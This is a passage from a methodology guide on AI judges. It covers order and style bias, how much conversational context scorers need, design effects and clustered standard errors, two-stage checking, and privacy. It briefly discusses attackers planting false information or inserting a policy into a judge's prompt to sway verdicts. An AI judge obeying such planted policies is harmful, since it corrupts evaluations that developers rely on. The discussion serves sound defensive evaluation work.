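Pairwise scoring adds a second output to the prompt, which can show the judge what the first is missing. In the 2018 translation experiment, for example, a version that used one name for the app exposed the inconsistency in a version that used three. But the judge can also be influenced by the order of the outputs or distracted by differences in style.

The order alone has a large effect on some judges. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a flip rate of 21.9% for a judge that writes out its verdict, compared with 0.19% for a reward model that scores one response at a time.

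Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether writing style can distract AI judges. They took pairs of chatbot answers, found which one the judge preferred, and had a language model rewrite the other to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. On average, the four open-weight judges they tested switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when comparing the two answers directly, but in only about 9% when scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7.

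Some of the 35% may not come from those styles. All three changes produced nearly the same average, between 34.9% and 35.5%, although assertiveness and flattery are quite different. A newer model rewrote answers from much older models, so it may have improved them in other ways. A rewrite with no change of style would have measured any such improvement. The comparison between the two kinds of scoring is more reliable because both used the same rewritten answers.

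In a second test, both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, which a program could check, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave the two answers equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately. Equal scores alone are weak evidence of good judgment, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would always produce a tie. But separate scoring also worked better when one answer broke an instruction. When that answer sounded assertive, the judges chose it much more often in direct comparisons, while their separate scores still favoured the answer that followed the instructions.

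AI judges can also be inconsistent when there are more than two answers. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank answers A and B alongside a third answer. Replacing the third answer reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases. In a separate test of direct comparisons, the models preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 8% to 11% of cases.

Irrelevant details can affect pointwise scores too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that scores can shift with the order of the scoring guide, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer. Pointwise scoring is still safer when an answer either meets a fixed standard or doesn't, but pairwise scoring is more useful when a fault, such as an omission, is hard to see without another answer for comparison.

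### Why the remedies conflict

A judge that ignores relevant context should pay more attention to its prompt, and a judge that follows irrelevant context should pay less. Suppose context would correct the judge's own opinion on R items and mislead it on W others. If the judge follows the context in a share r of the first group and a share w of the second, the net gain in correct verdicts is

rR − wW

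In a set of 1,000 items with R = 100 and W = 20, a rigid judge that follows context 20% of the time in both groups gains 20 correct verdicts and loses 4, for a net gain of 16. An adaptable judge that follows it 80% of the time gains 80 and loses 16, for a net gain of 64. But if planted false information raises W to 150, the rigid judge has a net loss of 10 correct verdicts and the adaptable one a net loss of 40. Raising r without raising w would be the real improvement, but a count of changed verdicts can't show this because it adds the two groups together.

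In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, r and w seem to rise together. The judges that changed the most verdicts when given the right explanation also tended to change the most when given an explanation that belonged to another request. Nemotron's safety model ranked first in all four comparisons. Alloula and colleagues warn that greater adaptability comes with "increased vulnerability to incorrect or irrelevant information". On average, the misplaced explanations caused no notable loss of accuracy, but Xie and Alanwar's results show that a stable average can hide many changed verdicts. The misplaced explanations were also easy to dismiss, because a definition of an unrelated word is much less likely to mislead a judge than a false definition of the right one, which the study didn't test.

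Most tests reward a judge only for trusting the added context or only for ignoring it. ContextualJudgeBench treats the supplied text as the authority, so a judge does well by deferring to it. A reward model trained this way might prefer an answer that repeats an error in the text to one that gets the fact right. In the anchoring study, every earlier label was wrong and every earlier score was random, so ignoring them was always the best policy. The instruction to disregard earlier labels worked well on the commercial messages, but the study doesn't show how many useful corrections a judge would miss if the earlier label were right.

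Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with numbered classes has the same drawback. It makes a judge more likely to follow an organisation's legitimate policy, but probably also a policy that an attacker has inserted into the prompt. A developer who controls the rules may accept that risk, while one who lets users supply them may prefer a judge that is less likely to follow policies in the prompt.

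An evaluator can measure how context helps or misleads an AI judge by having it score the same items with the right context, no context, unrelated context, and plausible but false context. For the slang word, the evaluator would supply its real definition, no definition, another word's definition, and a wrong definition of the word itself. The developer can leave information that should never affect the verdict, such as an earlier score, out of the prompt instead of relying on a better judge to ignore it.

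## Choosing how much context to give and what it costs

A scorer needs the facts that can change the correct verdict and is better off without the rest. Which facts those are depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose an online shop wants to test its customer-service chatbot on 500 past conversations, with four chatbot replies in each. In one of them, a customer asks, "Can I still send it back?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you have 30 days." The shop could plan its evaluation like this:

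1. Name the property. "Good service" is too vague to score. The shop chooses three properties: whether advice about returns is correct, whether replies are polite, and whether the chatbot asks for information the customer has already given.
2. Find the smallest unit in which the property can be seen. For politeness and advice about returns, this is a single reply. A repeated request for an order number shows only across several messages, so the unit is the conversation.
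3. List the context that could change the verdict. For advice about returns, this includes what "it" refers to, when it arrived, whether the customer has opened it, and the shop's policy. The customer's name can't change the correct verdict, so the shop leaves it out.
4. Score the same outputs with and without the context.
5. Swap in wrong context to test whether the scorer uses it.
6. Choose the aggregation rule. If 100 of the 2,000 replies are wrong, 95% are right. But the errors could affect as few as 25 conversations or as many as 100, so the share of conversations without an error is anywhere from 80% to 95%. The shop reports both figures.
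7. Report what the scorer saw, including anything the evaluator shortened or removed.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) also treats the unit as a real choice, because it holds that a conversation's quality depends on properties that accumulate over turns. For the last step, *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) is a useful example. It states that its AI judge received a summary of the conversation, the customer's question, a reference reply as guidance, and the reply under test. Readers can therefore tell that the judge could not notice when a reply contradicted a detail missing from the summary.

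For the fourth step, the shop takes 200 replies about returns. Staff with access to all the records find that 70% are correct. An AI judge passes 92% when it sees only the question and the reply, 85% when it also sees the conversation, and 73% when it sees the order record as well. Most of the improvement comes from the order record. The shop should also compare the verdicts one by one, since the judge's pass rate could match the staff's even if they disagree about which replies are correct.

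### Testing the scorer with wrong context

The drop from 92% to 73% doesn't prove that the judge used the order record, because a longer prompt might simply make it stricter. In a context-swap test, the shop keeps the reply the same, changes one fact in the context, and counts how many verdicts change. These are invented results for 100 replies:

| Change to the context | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
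|---|---|---|
| None (the judge scores everything again) | No | 3 |
| A different delivery address | No | 5 |
| A delivery date that reverses the correct verdict | Yes | 78 |

The repeat run measures the judge's random variation. Changing the address changes barely more verdicts than the repeat run does, while changing the date changes most of them, so this judge uses the relevant fact and mostly ignores the irrelevant one. If the new date had changed only 8 verdicts, the shop would have good reason to think the judge was ignoring the date.

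The shop has to know the correct verdict after each swap. If it shuffles order records at random, many replies will stay correct because the other customer's deadline hasn't passed either, and the judge should keep its verdict. The change also has to be one that a careful reader can notice, which Kim and colleagues confirmed for their mixed documents.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes similar safeguards for measuring changes in a model's behaviour. They include comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and fixing an equivalence margin in advance. The shop could likewise set its limit for the address swap before seeing the results.

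### How many earlier messages to show

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation crowd workers saw. They used 40 responses from conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Three workers rated each response for relevance (whether the film fits the request) and three for usefulness. Workers saw zero, three or seven earlier utterances, and those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message.

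Workers rated more responses as relevant, and more as useful, when they saw no earlier context. Siro and colleagues think workers gave responses the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. The majority label without context matched the one with seven utterances of context 61% of the time for relevance, but only 15% of the time for usefulness. Random labels would match about a third of the time if the three possible ratings were equally common, so context seems to have shifted the usefulness ratings in a consistent direction.

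The researchers also tried three short substitutes for the conversation. The table shows how well workers agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa):

| Context shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier utterances | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier utterances | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
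| GPT-4's statement of what the user wants | 0.51 | 0.53 |

More context improved agreement on relevance, but agreement on usefulness fell when workers saw seven utterances. In some conversations, the system recommended a film the user had already mentioned, and the user then said they would watch it. Seeing the repetition gave workers a reason to disagree about whether the recommendation was useful. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better ratings, since workers with less context may have agreed because none of them could see the repetition.

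The user's first request did best on both measures and is much quicker to read than a conversation. It worked partly because users in this dataset usually want the same kind of film throughout. In customer service, by contrast, someone who first writes about a broken kettle may later ask about a missing parcel. Siro and colleagues also note that workers who saw only the first request may have agreed on labels that weren't the most accurate. The researchers had to replace 15 of the summaries, and workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

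With only 40 responses, chance could easily move a kappa by 0.1. The researchers had no ratings from the actual users, so they don't claim to have found the best amount of context. The conversations were also short, at 10 or 11 utterances of about 14 words each, so seven utterances covered most of a conversation.

More recent work on longer conversations suggests that the right amount of context depends on the property being scored. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a language model labelled users' messages and companion chatbots' replies by type, such as emotional distress or advice. The labels were stable whether the model saw 4 turns or 16. But in *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026), an AI judge checked which earlier utterances were helpful for the final reply, and the helpful ones were often ten or more turns back. These results are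 compatible because a scorer can usually recognise advice from the last few messages, but may need a fact from the beginning of the conversation to check whether the advice is right.

One compromise is to show recent messages in full and older ones in summary. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much new information each remark adds to a discussion, gave its raters the last three utterances and a summary of what came before. In translation, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* showed raters the neighbouring sentences and supplied the whole document in a separate file in case they needed more.

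An evaluator can also increase the context until the verdicts stop changing. This works only if the test includes cases in which the deciding fact is far back. Verdicts may be the same with 4 and 16 messages, for example, because the deciding fact is 30 messages back.

### Showing a whole document to an AI judge

AI judges may check long documents less thoroughly than short ones. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three language models mark errors in translations. The models marked fewer errors in a whole document than in the same document split into segments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it checked whole documents, and about 1,000 when it checked the segments separately and the researchers combined the lists. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking translation systems as the texts got longer.

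Domhan and Zhu's solution is to show the judge the full document but ask about one sentence at a time. This largely stabilised the number of errors, especially for GPT-4o, and improved the rankings for long texts. They did not test whether the judges found more errors that depend on context. The method also can't penalise a translation for leaving out a whole sentence, because the judge only assesses sentences that are in the translation.

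Repeating the whole document for each sentence the judge scores increases the cost. If a translation has 20 sentences of 25 tokens each, the judge reads 500 tokens to score it once and 10,000 to score each sentence separately with the full translation as context. Doubling the length of the document quadruples the second figure. Prompt caching, which lets a model reuse its processing of text that several prompts begin with, makes this much cheaper.

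Human raters can spread the time it takes to read a document over all the sentences they score in it.

### Why related items carry less information

Scoring another sentence from the same document adds less information than scoring one from a new document. Sentences from the same document tend to get similar scores because they share an author, a subject and a level of difficulty.

The design effect measures this loss. If each document contributes m sentences, and the correlation between scores within a document is ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent sentences by a factor of

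1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 1,000 sentences come from documents of 10 sentences each, and scores within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The sentences then carry as much information as about 270 independent ones (1,000/3.7), and the standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times as large as it would be if all 1,000 were independent. If 80% of the sentences pass, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points instead of 2.5.

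Scoring more sentences from the same 100 documents helps very little, because however many the evaluator scores, they never carry more information than 333 independent sentences (100/0.3). Doubling the number of documents to 200, with 10 sentences from each, raises the equivalent number of independent sentences from 270 to 540.

The best number of sentences per document also depends on reading time. If it costs a to read a document and b to score each sentence, the most efficient number is

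m = √((a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If reading a document takes five minutes, scoring takes one minute per sentence, and the correlation between sentence scores within a document (ρ) is 0.3, the best number of sentences to score per document is about 3.4. For the same total time, scoring three or four sentences per document provides about 30% more information than scoring ten. However, scoring so few is a poor way to measure consistency across a document, because the rater might skip the sentence that contains the inconsistency.

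Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty from the scores without a separate value for ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each document, squares each document's total, and adds the squares. With n scores, where s_ic is score i in document c and s̄ is the overall average, the formula is

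SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²)

For example, take four documents with two sentences each. Both sentences pass in two of the documents and fail in the other two. The average score is 0.5, each document's differences from that average add up to 1 or −1, and the standard error is √4/8 = 0.25. Treating the eight sentences as independent gives about 0.18, which is too small because the second sentence in each document has the same result as the first and so adds no information.

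Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the unclustered one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. This ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the example above. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters (here, documents, passages or original questions) next to the number of items.

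The design effect can be much larger. It is around 40 in the industrial maintenance benchmark *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), where each rule produces about 45 questions and the correlation among them is about 0.9. The benchmark therefore provides as much information as about 130 independent questions, too few to separate its three leading models.

Clustered errors are unreliable when there are only a few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a resampling version on sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When all the tasks came from two code repositories, the 95% confidence intervals contained the full benchmark score only 53% of the time. When they came from one repository, the intervals never contained it, because a single repository can't show how much repositories differ. Estimating ρ from other systems' earlier results and widening the ordinary intervals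 to match raised the figure to 94–95%.

When two systems answer the same items, evaluators should analyse the difference in score on each item, which removes much of the variation in difficulty that both systems share. Clustering can still matter if one system is better only on certain subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on a benchmark of 14 subjects. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5.

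Repeated ratings of one item are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of the same answer by one AI judge carry as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The money is usually better spent on rating new documents than on rating the same ones again.

### Checking in two stages

Another way to save money is to score every output without context, then rescore only the suspicious ones with context. Suppose scoring an output costs 1 unit without context and 20 with it. For 10,000 outputs, the first pass costs 10,000 units. If it flags 5% of them, rescoring those 500 with context costs another 10,000. The total is 20,000 units, compared with 200,000 for scoring everything with context.

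The second stage corrects false alarms, but it can't recover harmful items that the first stage missed. Suppose that out of 10,000 items, 200 are harmful on their face and another 100 only in context. The blind scorer flags 180 of the 200. It can't recognise the other 100, so it flags about 5% of them by chance, or 5 items. Even if the second stage makes no mistakes, the evaluation finds 185 of the 300 harmful items and reports a harm rate of 1.85% instead of 3%.

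Raising the share of items the blind scorer flags to 20% would increase the total cost to 50,000 units but still catch only about 20 of the 100 items that need context.

A random sample of the unflagged items is more useful. Scoring 500 of them with context takes another 10,000 units and should find about six harmful ones. That would suggest that about 114 of the 9,500 unflagged items are harmful, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40 to 250. The sample shows that the first stage is missing many harmful items, though it doesn't find most of them.

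Finding no harmful items in the sample would not prove that the unflagged items contain none. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 57 of the unflagged items. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same calculation for safety tests. If a model produces harmful output 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 299 tests is just under 5%. For rarer harms, a clean result is very weak evidence. After 520 clean tests, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter.

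An evaluator can also choose items for the second stage by how much they seem to depend on context. *Is Context Helpful for Chat Translation Evaluation?* (2024) found that context helped automatic metrics most with segments of 20 characters or fewer. The shop could send the second stage very short replies, such as "Yes, that works", and replies that contain words such as "it" or "that". It could then use the random sample to check what this rule misses.

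### When to score units in isolation

Isolated scoring is the better choice when the property lies entirely within the unit. For example, a program can check whether a reply contains a working link without reading the conversation. In tests of *SpeechAnnotator* (2026), a system that labels recorded speech, context from the rest of the recording helped most with meaning and the speaker's characteristics, and less with voice quality, which is audible within the segment.

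Leaving context out is also better when it would bias the scorer. A judge who reads a customer's insults may excuse a rude reply, and a judge who sees an earlier score may give a later one that is closer to it. If the shop wants the same standard of politeness for everyone, it should show the judge only the reply. Context can also make scores worse when the scorer already has enough information. In the study of chat translation, adding earlier sentences to a metric that had a human reference translation either made no difference or made its scores less accurate.

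Another reason to give less context is exact repeatability. A developer checking whether yesterday's change broke something needs a test that gives the same verdict on the same output every time. A live order record may change overnight, and a language model may summarise the same conversation differently on each run. Saving a fixed copy of the context prevents these changes, but an AI judge's verdicts may still vary.

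Isolated scoring may be enough for weak systems. Läubli and colleagues suggest this for relatively low-quality machine translation. If most sentences contain obvious errors, an evaluator can rank the systems without checking for inconsistencies between sentences. The evaluator can add context once obvious errors are rare.

### Private and invented context

Real context often contains personal information. The conversations in *When Chatbots Accommodate* include intimate accounts of distress. The researchers received them with identifying details already removed. To protect the users' privacy and the readers' wellbeing, people read only a selected subset, and a language model labelled the rest. The researchers don't release the raw conversations, so outsiders can't easily check the labels against the full context.

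Removing personal details can also remove a fact the verdict depends on. If the shop deletes every date, the judge can no longer tell whether a customer has missed the return deadline. Moving all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days hides the real ones but keeps the intervals between them.

Invented conversations avoid exposing real customers but may be unrealistic. *ConVAWG* (2026) generates dialogues about violence against women and girls. Human raters read a summary of the scenario and descriptions of the people involved, and could flag any utterance that was clearly unrealistic or didn't fit the context. This check can catch implausible dialogues, but not an unrealistic mix of cases across the whole set. All the shop's invented customers could be believable even if half of them had missed the return deadline, when only one in fifty real customers does. The shop could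 correct this by matching the mix to totals from its order records, which it can calculate without showing anyone an individual order.
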